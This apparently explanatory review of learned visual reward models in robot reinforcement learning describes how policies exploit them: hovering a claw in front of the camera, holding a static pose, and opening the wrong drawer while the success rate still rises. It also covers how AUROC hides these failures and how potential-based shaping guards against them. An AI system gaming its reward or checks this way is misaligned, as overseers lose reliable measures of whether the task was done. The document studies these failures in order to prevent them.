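A reward model can err by rewarding a failure (a false positive) or by giving nothing for a success (a false negative). Suppose the reward comes once, at the end of the episode, with probability *a* after a success and probability *b* after a particular failure that the robot can reliably produce. If *a* is larger than *b* for every such failure, succeeding is still the best policy, even if *a* is only 0.15. Learning is slower at that rate, because only about one success in seven earns a reward. But if *b* is larger than *a* for even one failure, that failure becomes the best policy, even if the model rarely rewards other failures.

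The second peg task fits this account. Gumbsch and colleagues rewrote the instruction to eliminate false positives, which on this task reduced the share of unfinished clips marked successful from 1.4% to zero. Policies trained with the new instruction succeeded more often, even though it also cut the share of finished clips marked successful from 33.3% to 6.7%. The clip percentages come from the same three demonstrations used to choose the instruction, so the error rates on the robot's own rollouts were probably different.

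Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, compare the two kinds of error more directly, though in games instead of on robots. In one game, Montezuma's Revenge, a character has to climb ladders, avoid falls and fetch a key before leaving through a door. The researchers wrote reward functions that used the character's position, taken directly from the game, so they could start with correct rewards and add one kind of error at a time. Most runs also included a novelty bonus, which rewarded the agent for reaching unfamiliar screens.

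| Rewards used in training | Runs that reached the exit |
|---|---|
| The game's own reward only | 0% |
| Novelty bonus | 100% |
| Novelty bonus and correct rewards for each subgoal | 100% |
| The same, with small rewards for merely coming near a subgoal | 73.3% |
| The same as the correct version, but with subgoals rewarded in any order | 16.7% |

In the last version, the agent kept pursuing the reward for walking to the door, which it couldn't open without the key. Completing every subgoal would still have earned the highest total reward, so the optimal policy was still the intended one, but the agent didn't learn it in time. False positives can therefore do harm without changing the optimal policy, by rewarding behavior that is easier to learn first.

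Huang and colleagues compare a run with only the novelty bonus to one whose reward model misses every success. Because such runs always reached the exit, they conclude that false positives are worse than missed successes. That conclusion depends on the novelty bonus. The first row of the table shows that without it, an agent with no subgoal rewards never reached the exit, while an agent with correct subgoal rewards always did. Missing every success is harmless only if something else leads the agent to the goal, and a robot trained on a visual reward alone has no other guidance. For example, every stick-pulling clip in the earlier table received a reward of zero, which leaves the optimizer no differences in reward to learn from.

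Another test compared deleting the rewards for a given share of the subgoal states with adding one-off rewards of 0.1 at the same share of locations on the map. Adding rewards lowered performance more.

### The theory behind the asymmetry

Huang and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument, based on earlier work on heuristic-guided reinforcement learning. The true reward is 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. A heuristic h(s) estimates V\*(s), the highest return obtainable from state s, and training adds this estimate to the reward. A constant β between 0 and 1 sets how much the heuristic counts, with smaller values giving it more weight. The trained policy's shortfall from the best possible return then has one part that comes from imperfect optimization and another, the bias, that comes from errors in the heuristic. The bias is at most (1 − β)γ(U + O), where

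U = E_π\*[ Σ (βγ)^(t−1) · (V\*(s_t) − h(s_t)) ]

O = E_π[ Σ γ^(t−1) · (h(s_t) − Ṽ\*(s_t)) ]

Both sums run over the steps t = 1, 2, …, and Ṽ\* is the highest return obtainable when the reward includes the heuristic.

U is the sum of the underestimates along the path of the best policy, π\*. That path is fixed, so training can't increase U. O is the sum of the overestimates along the path of the policy being trained, π, and training pushes this policy toward states with high estimates. Overestimates can therefore increase O further by leading the policy into states with more of them.

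Huang and colleagues prove that O is never positive if the heuristic h is pessimistic. A heuristic is pessimistic if, in every state s, h(s) is at most the best available value of r + γh(s′), the immediate reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state.

Scattered false negatives can also break the inequality. If a state has a correct estimate of 0.9, but every state that can follow it has a wrong estimate of 0 and no reward arrives in between, the right-hand side is 0, which is less than 0.9. So the proof covers a heuristic that is consistently low, but not a detector that recognizes some stages of a task and misses others. The argument also compares upper limits on the shortfall, and a higher limit doesn't by itself mean a worse policy. Huang and colleagues say that their very sparse tasks may exaggerate the harm from false positives, and that rewarding partly correct behaviour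 can sometimes help exploration.

They also tested a learned reward, fine-tuning CLIP on expert play and using its similarity scores as an extra reward. In two of the three games, agents trained this way did much worse than agents with no learned reward. In one of these, a survival game called Crafter, the agents' score fell from 16.8 to 10.8 or less, even though about 98% of the pairs that the reward model accepted in a validation test were correct. Part of that drop occurred because the fixed list of instructions was a poor fit for a game in which monsters attack at unpredictable times. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents collected rewards even for falling off cliffs. Expert players rarely fall off cliffs, so a validation set made from their play does little to test how the reward model scores a fall.

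### What the camera records during an exploit

Documented exploits differ, and the differences affect what could fix them. The nut in the air is an almost-finished state. In the can task, the success detector likewise tended to output 1 when the gripper had only picked up the can. Similarity scores have the same weakness. When Huang and colleagues joined pairs of instructions into one and showed the reward model a recording of only the first half, the similarity stayed high. A person watching any of these recordings would see at once that the task wasn't done.

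Camera-angle illusions are harder to detect, even for people. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) recounts a 2017 experiment in which people watched pairs of short clips and chose the one in which a robot claw came closer to grasping an object. The claw learned to hover between the camera and the object, where it appeared to be holding the object. Because the illusion comes from the camera angle, it would also affect a pretrained reward model.

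A camera maps every point along a line of sight to the same pixel, so a single image doesn't record distance directly. If the object is a metre from the camera and the claw is 10 cm in front of it, the claw looks only 11% larger than it would at the object's distance. Images of a real grasp and a fake one can be almost identical, and more training data won't let a reward model separate them reliably from that view. The 2017 team solved this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge. A second camera at another angle would also supply the missing information.

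A robot can also earn reward when it fails outside the camera's view. In Xu and Denil's lifting task, the arm dropped the banana while its gripper was out of view, and the predicted reward stayed high. The image still differs from one of a successful lift, so the error is partly due to missing training data. A reward model that had learned to give no credit when the gripper isn't visible would avoid it.

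A policy can also exploit a reward model by holding a static pose. Xu and Denil's walker learned to hold a position that looks like walking without going anywhere, and its reward model scored this highly. A walking robot and one frozen in mid-stride can look identical in a single frame, so any score computed from one frame at a time is open to this exploit if the task involves movement. This isn't a problem when the task is to reach a pose, as it was for the simulated humanoid that had to kneel.

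This problem could be worse with similarity scores if factors other than success change them a lot. When Gumbsch and colleagues computed RoboCLIP's raw score on successful demonstrations of the same task, the values differed by up to a factor of a thousand. A policy might gain more reward from whatever causes these differences than from completing the task. Gumbsch and colleagues rescaled the scores before training, and the policies still failed, but they don't describe what the policies did instead.

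### Whether exploits look strange to people

Image classifiers can be fooled by adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly or oddly so that the classifier reports something people don't see in them. A policy might in principle discover a physical equivalent, such as an apparently meaningless arrangement of arm and objects that the reward model scores as a perfect success.

None of the experiments above shows a robot earning reward through image changes too small for a person to notice. The closest case is the arm that hid the cubes, which Xu and Denil describe as outside the reward model's training distribution, but a person can see that the arm is in the way. Singh and colleagues smooth the classifier's scores because small changes to an image can drastically change a network's output, but they don't report a robot that exploited this. In the drawer experiments, most of the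 highest-scoring rollouts plainly showed the robot opening the wrong drawer.

This is only weak evidence that strange exploits are rare. Researchers tend to illustrate failures that readers will understand, and many papers report success rates without showing what the failed policies did. Singh and colleagues' three success rates of zero could reflect almost any behavior. A classifier trained on 80 pictures of success for a single task also seems more likely than a large pretrained model to reward a meaningless scene, so strange exploits might have occurred in the older experiments without anyone describing them.

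### Which images a robot can produce

Exploits can also be expected to look ordinary because a robot can change the camera image only by moving itself and the things it touches. Someone who attacks an image classifier on a computer can change each pixel separately. The images that Gumbsch and colleagues gave to their vision-language model measured 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, so such an attacker could adjust 150,528 numbers. For an arm with seven joints, a gripper and one rigid nut, 14 numbers describe the whole scene: seven joint angles, the gripper's opening, and six for the nut's position and orientation. With a fixed camera and constant lighting, every image the robot can produce corresponds to some setting of those 14 numbers, so the robot cannot produce almost any of the images that the attacker could construct.

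The robot also has to find its exploit by trial and error, because reinforcement learning gives it only a score for each rollout. An attacker with access to the network can calculate which pixel changes will raise the score. If a high score requires tilting the nut to within a tenth of a degree of a particular angle, random exploration will seldom find it, and a motor that isn't that precise can't repeat it. Exploits that survive training therefore tend to work across a wide range of positions, such as holding a nut roughly above a peg or putting an arm roughly in front of a camera.

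Fourteen numbers are enough for every exploit described here, and some set-ups give the robot more control over the picture. A cloth can fold in countless ways, so describing its shape takes many more numbers. With a camera on its wrist, a robot can change the entire image by turning the camera, or darken it by pressing the lens against the table. In the can task, Gumbsch and colleagues gave the policy images from a gripper-mounted camera but always gave the success detector a third-person view to make success easier to judge. This also prevented the robot from pointing the detector's camera somewhere else.

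## Task success and wrong-object failures that rise together

The robot that held a nut in the air never completed its task, so anyone counting successes would have noticed the problem. But a policy can also exploit a reward model while its success rate climbs, as Luo and colleagues found on the drawer task described earlier. Training against Robometer increased how often the robot opened the requested middle drawer and how often it opened the wrong one by about the same amount.

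### The drawer experiment

The simulated cabinet has three drawers, and the upper one starts partly open. A rollout again counts as a success if the middle drawer ends at least 54 mm open in the simulator. It counts as a wrong-object failure if the middle drawer falls short of 54 mm and the upper one ends more than 20 mm further out than it started. All remaining rollouts count as other failures, and in most of these the robot achieves little.

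Robometer takes as input the instruction "open the middle drawer" and eight evenly spaced frames of the rollout, filmed by a camera that the policy doesn't use. At the end of the rollout, the policy receives a single reward, which is Robometer's estimated probability of success at the last frame.

To isolate the effect of the reward, Luo and colleagues also trained policies on the simulator's completion signal, which is the middle drawer's final opening divided by 54 mm and capped at 1. They kept the initial policy, drawer layout, PPO settings and training budget the same, and trained five policies on each of these two rewards. They then trained three policies on RoboReward-8B's grade and three on the recipe that Robometer's developers published for online training, which adds up progress estimates and stops the episode when the success estimate is high enough.

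The table gives changes in percentage points, with 95% intervals, from the initial rates of 17.2% success and 14.1% wrong-object failures. The last column counts every rollout that pulled the upper drawer more than 20 mm further out, including those that also opened the middle one.

| Reward | Success | Wrong-object failure | Upper drawer opened, any outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 ± 3.4 | +10.9 ± 3.6 | +15.7 ± 3.8 |
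| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 ± 4.7 | +11.6 ± 3.8 | +14.7 ± 4.0 |
| Robometer's recipe | +5.7 ± 3.2 | +11.1 ± 3.4 | +15.0 ± 4.0 |
| Simulator's completion signal | +13.9 ± 4.4 | +1.6 ± 3.6 | +5.0 ± 4.6 |

All three learned rewards increased both task success and wrong-object failures, while the completion signal increased success and left wrong-object failures roughly unchanged. An engineer who tracked only the success rate under Robometer would have seen it rise from 17% to 27% and concluded that training was working.

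Because five runs per reward is a small sample, Luo and colleagues added three more runs of each on a second machine. Across all eight runs, training with Robometer raised task success by 10.0 points and wrong-object failures by 10.2 points. The smallest rise in wrong-object failures among the eight Robometer runs was 7.4 points, and the largest among the eight completion runs was 4.1, so the difference between the two rewards is unlikely to be due to chance.

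The increase in failures doesn't depend much on the exact definition of failure, since any threshold for the upper drawer between 5 and 50 mm gives an increase of 10 to 12 points. The Robometer policies ended up about as far from the initial policy as the completion policies did, at 2.46 against 2.33 nats of KL divergence per decision, so the difference between the groups doesn't come from one having been optimized more.

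### Where the extra failures came from

Over the eight Robometer runs, the share of rollouts ending in failures other than wrong-object failures fell by 20.1 points. Wrong-object failures rose by 10.2 points, and successes that opened the middle drawer but also pulled out the upper one rose by 5.1. Clean successes, which opened the middle drawer and left the upper one alone, rose by only 4.8 points, about a quarter of the drop in other failures. Under the completion signal, other failures fell by 16.4 points, and clean successes rose by about two thirds of that amount.

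The success rate therefore makes Robometer look better than it was. Its policies trailed the completion policies by 4.5 points on success as defined and by 5.9 points on clean success. Whether the second figure matters depends on the job. Opening an extra drawer in a kitchen wastes a few seconds, but opening an extra valve might do serious damage.

A second study used another drawer layout and a different initial policy, which succeeded in 23.0% of test episodes. The increases under Robometer were smaller, at 8.4 ± 3.6 points for success and 3.8 ± 3.0 for wrong-object failures. Rewarding each increment of true completion raised success by 13.3 points and lowered wrong-object failures by 1.6, a decrease within the margin of error. This initial policy is a less clean starting point because earlier stages of its training used RoboReward and Robometer.

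Each test episode in this study starts from the same conditions before and after training, so its two outcomes can be compared. Across five runs, training turned 302 failures other than wrong-object ones into successes and 189 into wrong-object failures. Only 45 successes became wrong-object failures, and 50 wrong-object failures became successes. Training mostly converted failures that achieved little into one of the two outcomes that score well, as the reweighting rule predicts for weak optimization.

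The reward curve would not have revealed the problem either. On this layout, Robometer's mean score rose by 0.061 when the policy trained on Robometer and by 0.056 when it trained on true completion. Robometer's scores barely distinguish the two groups of policies, although one opens the wrong drawer more often.

### The same policies on a physical arm

Luo and colleagues then tested policies from the first layout, trained entirely in simulation, on a Franka Research 3 arm in front of a real cabinet built to match the simulated one. In each of 120 rounds, the arm ran the initial policy, one Robometer policy and one completion policy once each, in random order. The rounds alternated among the three training runs for each reward, so each run got 40 trials. A trial counted as a success if the middle drawer opened at least 6 cm.

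| Policy | Success | Wrong-object failure |
|---|---|---|
| Initial policy | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on completion | 20.0% | 10.0% |

Policies trained with the Robometer reward had a wrong-object failure rate 14.2 percentage points higher than those trained with the completion reward, with a 95% interval from 4.2 to 25.0. The team chose this comparison before the first trial. The three Robometer policies opened the wrong drawer 9, 11 and 9 times in 40 trials each, and the three completion policies did so 3, 5 and 4 times.

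The success figures are less certain. Success on the physical arm was 6.7 points higher after Robometer training, but the margin of error is 9.2 points, so the true change could be zero. The hardware trials confirm that wrong-object failures increase. They are also consistent with success rising at the same time, but the simulation is stronger evidence for that. In an earlier hardware trial with policies from the second layout, wrong-object failures rose from 22.5% before Robometer training to 37.5% after, but with only 40 trials per policy the difference could be chance.

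Robometer's scores on the real videos help explain the result. Across the initial policy's 120 trials, its average score was 0.59 for wrong-object failures, 0.34 for successes and 0.01 for other failures. With only 10 wrong-object failures and 13 successes, it is uncertain which of those two groups scores higher, but both clearly score well above the other failures.

### Why a good accuracy figure hides the problem

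Before training against a reward model, engineers usually test whether it separates successes from failures. A common measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. Perfect separation gives 1, and random scores give 0.5. On the initial policy's 512 rollouts, Robometer's AUROC was 0.850, which most people would accept.

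That figure is an average over pairs of rollouts, and most of the pairs are easy. The 512 rollouts contained 88 successes, 72 wrong-object failures and 352 other failures. A randomly chosen failure is therefore a wrong-object failure with probability λ = 72/424, or 0.17. The overall AUROC splits exactly into two parts:

AUROC = λ · A_wrong + (1 − λ) · A_other

A_wrong is the chance that a success outscores a wrong-object failure, and A_other is the chance that it outscores one of the other failures. Luo and colleagues measured A_wrong at 0.539 and A_other at 0.914, which gives a weighted average of 0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 = 0.850. Robometer was very good at telling a success from a failure in which the robot had barely moved anything, but little better than chance at telling the right drawer from the wrong one.

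The weights make the overall AUROC insensitive to wrong-object failures, the type that training increases. Even if every wrong-object failure had outscored every success, making A_wrong 0, the overall AUROC would still have been 0.76. Something close to this happened on the second layout, where successes outscored wrong-object failures in only 37% of pairs but the overall AUROC was 0.813.

Repeating the test after training wouldn't help much. On the first layout, wrong-object failures make up a third of all failures after Robometer training. If the two component values stayed the same, the overall AUROC would fall only to about 0.79, which could easily be mistaken for ordinary variation.

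Reporting A_wrong separately and requiring it to exceed one half is not enough. A_wrong was barely above one half on the first layout, and wrong-object failures still rose by more than 10 points, because they only had to score higher than the average rollout to become more common.

Lee and colleagues found that more accurate reward models give better policies, and these results are consistent with that. Their measure was how often the policies succeeded, and success rose here too. Accuracy and success can be highly correlated even while the share of wrong-object failures grows, because a success rate counts all failures alike.

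### What Robometer responds to

To find out why policies scored so well with the wrong drawer, Luo and colleagues rescored 3,584 recorded rollouts from the initial policy and six trained ones, using the same frames but different instructions. The table shows Robometer's average success estimates.

| Instruction | Rollouts that opened the middle drawer | Rollouts that opened only the upper drawer |
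|---|---|---|
| "open the middle drawer" | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| "open the top drawer" | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| "open the bottom drawer" | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| "pick up the cup" | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Asking for a cup brings every score close to zero, so the instruction does have an effect. But the words "middle", "top" and "bottom" have almost none of the effect they should. When the instruction named the top drawer, rollouts that opened the middle drawer scored higher than those that opened the top one. When it named the bottom drawer, which neither group had opened, both groups scored slightly higher than they did with the original instruction.

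RoboReward-8B made the same mistake. When the prompt specified the top drawer, its scores averaged 4.91 out of 5 for rollouts that opened the middle drawer and 4.83 for those that opened the top one.

The damage could therefore depend on which drawer the user requests. With the middle drawer as the target, success scored slightly above the wrong-object failure. If the target were the top drawer, opening the middle one would be the wrong-object failure, and on these recordings it outscores success by 0.15. Nobody has trained a policy on that version of the task, but strong optimization on it would probably favour the wrong drawer.

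Robometer's training data included videos paired with other tasks' instructions. In about half of these pairs, Liang and colleagues took the video and the instruction from the same dataset so that the model couldn't rely on differences between laboratories. This seems to have taught the model to distinguish drawers from cups. Luo and colleagues attribute the remaining error to a lack of pairs in which the robot performs the same action on a neighbouring object.

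### Three cube placements with different predictions

Luo and colleagues explained the main Robometer result on the drawer task after seeing it. The stacking task allowed a stricter test because they could predict the outcome before training any policy. In that task, the target is a bright red cube, and the decoy is a second cube that is either almost the same red or plain blue. A wrong-object failure occurs when the robot stacks the decoy instead of the target.

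The initial policy learned from 48 demonstrations, half stacking the target cube and half the decoy. Swapping the two cubes largely reversed which one the policy stacked, which is why wrong stacks compete with correct ones. Robometer's average scores with the near-red decoy were as follows.

| Cube stacked | Taken from the first position | Taken from the second position |
|---|---|---|
| Bright red target | 0.55 | 0.73 |
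| Near-red decoy | 0.52 | 0.67 |

The reward favours whichever cube is in the second position. Position changes the score by 0.15 to 0.18, while the identity of the cube changes it by only 0.03 to 0.06. The instruction doesn't mention position, so this preference is an error.

Luo and colleagues predicted that training would increase wrong stacks when the decoy was in the second position, but not when the target was there. With the decoy in that position, wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69% of rollouts in three Robometer runs. Training on true success in the same placement eliminated them. With the cubes swapped, Robometer training reduced wrong stacks from 18% to zero.

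In the swapped placement, wrong stacks scored 0.52, well above the average of 0.34 for all rollouts, so a rule that compared them with that average would have predicted an increase. They disappeared instead, because the alternative was a correct stack, which scored 0.73.

In the third placement, the decoy was again in the second position, but half of the training episodes used the blue cube. Robometer gave blue stacks only 0.12 to 0.17, so the reward strongly favoured the target in those episodes. The policy chose the same position for both colours, and the first position scored higher on average across the two. The team had predicted that wrong stacks would not increase, and they fell from 18% to zero, including in tests with the near-red decoy. Adding episodes with an obviously different decoy was therefore enough to reverse the outcome in the placement where Robometer had done the most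 harm.

Success rose to 88% and 84% in the two harmless placements. Someone who tested the reward in only one of them would have had good reason to trust it, but could have got mostly wrong stacks after swapping the cubes.

### Runs in which success fell too

Luo and colleagues also trained policies by freezing the network and training only a small selector to choose among the 24 noise sequences. In nine of these runs, the selector's score and wrong-object failures clearly rose, but its success count fell. Five were drawer runs with Robometer. The other four were stacking runs with LIV, the image-and-sentence similarity model, which the team tested with the blue decoy. The table pools the test rollouts of each group.

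| Task, reward and outcome | Initial selector | Trained on the visual reward | Trained on true completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, Robometer: success | 19% | 7% | 77% |
| Drawer, Robometer: wrong-object failure | 18% | 83% | 4% |
| Stacking, LIV: success | 32% | 6% | 88% |
| Stacking, LIV: wrong-object failure | 28% | 69% | 7% |

In two of the nine runs, the drop in success was small enough to be chance.

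Even with the network frozen, the selector had to learn very little to cause this sort of damage. Each drawer episode starts from the same scene, so a given noise sequence leads to similar behaviour each time, and some of the 24 sequences lead to the wrong drawer. Always choosing one sequence out of 24 takes a KL divergence of only log 24, or about 3.2 nats. The trained drawer selectors reached 2.07 nats on average and raised Robometer's mean score by 0.31 to 0.49, compared with 0.06 for full fine-tuning on the second layout. The selectors had therefore optimized the score much further, to the point where the highest-scoring behaviour displaces everything else. In the rollouts from these runs, a success outscored a wrong-object failure in only about 20% of pairs.

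When selectors trained on true completion learned to stack the right cube, their LIV scores fell slightly. The scores moved by less than 0.01 in either direction, but the training algorithm rescales rewards within each batch, so even differences this small can steer the policy if they are consistent.

These nine runs come from the two combinations of task and reward in which every run went wrong, so they don't indicate how common the problem is. The full set has 20 runs, which give 29 cases because the team tested each stacking run with both decoys. Wrong-object failures clearly increased in 11 of those cases. LIV never clearly increased them on the drawer task, but it also didn't reliably teach the robot to open the right drawer.

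Other choices in the study limit how far its rates generalize. All the training used two simulated tasks, with one to eight runs per reward, and the hardware trials covered only the drawers. RoboReward-8B and Robometer's recipe each had three runs on a single drawer layout. For the first layout, Luo and colleagues tried twelve arrangements eight times each and chose the most successful of those with two to six successes. They therefore studied a policy that fails often, and under the reweighting rule, high-scoring failures have the most room to grow in such a policy. Both tasks also place a similar object within reach, whereas a robot with only one drawer in front of it couldn't choose the wrong one.

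### Robometer and RoboReward on a cluttered table

Before *CriticHack*, Liang and colleagues had already seen a physical robot learn from a reward model, RoboReward, that rewarded the wrong object. This happened in the DSRL experiment where Robometer's scores raised success from 20% to 85%. The robot had to take a bowl out of a tall dish rack on a cluttered table and put it down. They also trained the same initial policy, a general-purpose robot model called π₀, with scores from the 4-billion-parameter version of RoboReward. In both cases, the reward model also determined when an episode had succeeded and should end.

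RoboReward often gave its top grade when the robot picked up something other than the bowl. The episode then ended early and the policy received credit for the wrong action. During training, RoboReward marked 51 attempts as successes, but 45 of those attempts had failed. Robometer marked 18 as successes, all correctly.

Even so, the RoboReward policy's success rate rose from 20% to 55%. That is 11 successes in 20 test trials, compared with 17 in 20 for the Robometer policy. If the two policies were equally good, a gap at least that wide would appear in roughly 8% of such comparisons, so the false-positive counts are the stronger evidence. This is another case of success improving under a reward model that also rewards taking the wrong object. Liang and colleagues don't report how often the robot took the wrong object before and after training, so it isn't clear whether that failure also became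 more common.

The gap was wider on a two-stage task, in which the robot had to put a toy corn cob in a pot and then put the lid on. Training with Robometer raised success from 20% to 70%, while training with RoboReward left it at 20%. The initial policy tended to drop the corn near the pot. RoboReward often gave this a perfect score, and the episode moved on to the lid. After RoboReward training, the policy often dropped the corn in various parts of the dish rack.

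The comparison is somewhat unfair to RoboReward, because Lee and colleagues trained it to grade finished episodes and used it that way in their own robot experiments. Checking for success during an episode gives a reward model more chances to produce a false positive, and a single top grade ends the attempt.

Liang and colleagues present Robometer as the model that avoids wrong-object errors, and they show a recording in which its progress estimate stays low while the robot grasps the wrong object. But Luo and colleagues find the same class of error in Robometer. On their drawer task, it did no better than the 8-billion-parameter RoboReward. The two rewards raised wrong-object failures by 9.2 and 9.7 points compared with training on completion.

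The most likely explanation is that Robometer's resistance depends on how closely the wrong object resembles the right one. The stacking scores support this, since the same action scored less than 0.2 with a blue decoy and more than 0.5 with a near-red one. A bowl differs in both shape and position from most things on a cluttered table, whereas two drawers may differ only in their height within the cabinet. Training a physical robot online against Robometer with such a cabinet would connect the two sets of results, but neither team did this.

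## Anchoring dense visual rewards to a success signal

In the bowl experiment, the reward model determined both the robot's reward at each step and when the episode ended. Even if the model scores every image correctly, a policy may receive more reward by leaving a task unfinished, depending on how engineers turn scores into rewards. A common remedy is to reward completion through a separate success signal and add the visual score in a form that doesn't change which policy is best.

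### Lingering and ending early

Suppose a robot has almost put a cup in its place, and a progress model correctly scores the scene at 0.9. The discount factor is 0.99, 200 steps remain, and finishing ends the episode. If the robot receives the score as its reward at every step, holding the cup still earns

0.9 × (1 + 0.99 + … + 0.99¹⁹⁹) = 0.9 × (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰) / (1 − 0.99) ≈ 78

Putting the cup down earns a single reward of 1, so a robot that receives 0.9 at every step for almost finishing can earn more by delaying. A more accurate reward model wouldn't help, since 0.9 is the right score for a nearly finished task. *Fiatlux* (2026), a benchmark in which a humanoid robot climbs a ladder and replaces a light bulb, avoids such repeated rewards for this reason. A bulb in its socket stays there, so a robot rewarded for it at every step would earn the most by waiting until time ran out.

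One fix is to continue the episode after success, so that the finished task earns 1 at every remaining step. Finishing is then worth about 87, compared with 78 for holding the cup still. But if the reward model scored the finished scene at 0.85 instead, holding the cup still would again be worth more. A physical robot would also spend much of its training time idle after finishing the task.

Liang and colleagues instead penalize time. In their recipe for Robometer, the robot receives a reward of −1 plus the predicted progress at every step. When the predicted probability of success exceeds 0.6, the episode ends, and the reward for the last step is the predicted progress without the −1. Holding the cup at a predicted progress of 0.9 now gives a reward of −0.1 per step, or about −8.7 in total, so the robot has no incentive to delay finishing.

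However, the penalty makes ending the episode valuable in itself. Suppose the scene scores 0.5 until the episode ends. Opening the right drawer takes 100 steps, while opening the wrong one takes 50 and also triggers the success test. The return is then about −31 for the right drawer, −19 for the wrong drawer, and −43 for opening neither for 200 steps. Opening the wrong drawer gives the highest return, and the sooner the robot opens it, the higher that return is. Other events that end an episode have the same effect. If a person stops the robot whenever it drops something, dropping things can increase its return.

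The two-stage task with the corn and the lid had a similar incentive. Liang and colleagues subtracted 2 from the reward at each step until the reward model detected the corn in the pot, and 1 at each step afterwards. Reaching the second stage therefore always raised the reward per step, even if the corn had landed beside the pot, which RoboReward often counted as in the pot.

Luo and colleagues checked Robometer's success test on 4,464 recorded drawer rollouts. The test fired on 89% of wrong-object failures, 73% of successes and less than 2% of other failures. On average it fired at step 236 of 300 in wrong-object failures and at step 295 in successes, so opening the wrong drawer also ended the per-step penalty sooner. Successes earned more reward than wrong-object failures in 20% of pairs when the reward was only Robometer's final success estimate. Under the full recipe, they did so in 12.5%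 of pairs, and thresholds of 0.5 and 0.7 gave similar results. Even so, training on the full recipe increased wrong-object failures about as much as training on the success estimate alone. Most of the damage therefore probably came from errors in the success estimate, which both rewards use, and less from the per-step penalty.

### Rewarding changes in the score

Another option is to reward changes in the score instead of its level, so that holding still earns nothing. But if the robot earns reward for increases and loses nothing for decreases, it can keep earning reward by repeatedly opening and closing a drawer until the episode ends.

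*Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) tested this in simulated grid worlds. An agent had to find the only gap in a wall, or in a line of lava that ended the episode on contact. Reaching the goal always earned a reward of up to 1, and most groups of agents also received a reward based on their distance from the goal. The table shows how often each group reached the goal after training, averaged over ten runs.

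| Reward added to the goal reward | Wall | Lava |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 76% |
| Increases in closeness only, straight-line distance | 0% | 0% |
| Potential-based shaping, straight-line distance | 97% | 61% |
| Potential-based shaping, shortest open path | 98% | 93% |

None of the 20 agents learned either task when rewarded only for increases. They could earn about 2 in discounted reward by stepping back and forth between two neighbouring squares, more than they would get for reaching the goal, and they moved in loops in almost every test episode.

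The last two rows use potential-based shaping, from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. For each step from state s to state s′, it adds

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the success reward. The potential Φ can be any function that scores states, such as a visual progress score. Over an episode of T steps, the discounted sum of these additions is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + … + [γ^T Φ(s_T) − γ^(T−1) Φ(s_(T−1))] = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

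Every potential between the first and last states is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. If Φ is zero in the state where the episode ends, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The policy has no influence on the starting state, so shaping changes the expected return of every policy by the same amount. The ranking of policies therefore stays the same, even if Φ is completely wrong. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that, without more knowledge of the environment, no other kind of added reward is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged.

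In the cup example, each step of holding still now costs 0.009, and the last step takes back the potential that remains.

| Payment | Hold for 200 steps | Finish at once |
|---|---|---|
| Score at every step | 78 | 1 |
| Score at every step, minus 1 until success | −8.7 | 1 |
| Success reward plus potential-based shaping | −0.9 | 0.1 |

Under shaping, finishing earns exactly 1 more than holding, which is the success reward.

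The visual score can still speed up learning. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved for several learning algorithms that potential-based shaping has the same effect as adding the potential Φ to the learner's initial estimates of future reward. When the visual score is used as Φ, it serves as a first guess about how promising each scene is, which the learner can correct from the successes it experiences.

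### What the proof requires

The potential has to be zero wherever an episode ends. Suppose a safety stop ends an episode after 10 steps, in a scene that scores 0.9. If the potential keeps that value, the robot gains 0.99¹⁰ × 0.9, or about 0.81, without doing the task. Succeeding after 100 steps would earn it only about 0.74, counting both the success reward and a final potential of 1, so it would do better by triggering the safety stop. With a final potential of zero, the robot earns nothing for the safety stop and 0.37 for the success.

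Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, apply the same rule to episodes that a time limit cuts off. Khabibullaev and Dandekar keep the potential at the cutoff and calculate the error this could cause. With a discount of 0.99, the error is at most 4% of the largest potential after 324 steps but could reach 60% after 50 steps, so the rule matters more in short episodes.

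*Fiatlux* rewards changes in progress but deliberately keeps the final value as partial credit for where the robot ended up. This could change which policy is best, but each kind of progress can add at most 5 or 10 points to an episode's total, however long it lasts, so the robot cannot accumulate reward by waiting.

The potential may change during training if the reward model keeps learning. The terms still cancel as long as the robot loses the same score on leaving a scene that it gained on reaching it. If an update raises a scene's score from 0.5 to 0.8 while the robot is in it, and the reward code uses the new score for the departure, the robot gains 0.5 on arrival but loses 0.8 on leaving, and no later step restores the 0.3 difference. One way to avoid this is to recompute all stored rewards with the latest model after each update.

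It is less clear whether the guarantee holds when the potential comes from camera images. Krack, Jülg and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Rewarding DINO* that it doesn't formally apply to their image-based scores, because two states can produce the same image and still differ in something that matters for the task. That may be too cautious, because the cancellation works for any sequence of numbers. Khabibullaev and Dandekar make a related argument for agents that see only the squares around them. Since the sum telescopes along every path, shaping leaves the ranking of such policies unchanged, apart from the small time-limit error. By the same reasoning, a blocked camera makes the score a worse guide but doesn't change which policy earns the most, provided the code scores each frame once and uses that number in both terms.

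### Shaping with learned visual scores

In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) tested how much the form of the reward matters. Their method, VLM-PBRS, uses a vision-language model to judge which of two images from the robot's own attempts is closer to the goal. A small network learns a score from these judgments, and the score serves as the potential. The comparisons continue throughout training, and the method recomputes the stored rewards each time the network changes.

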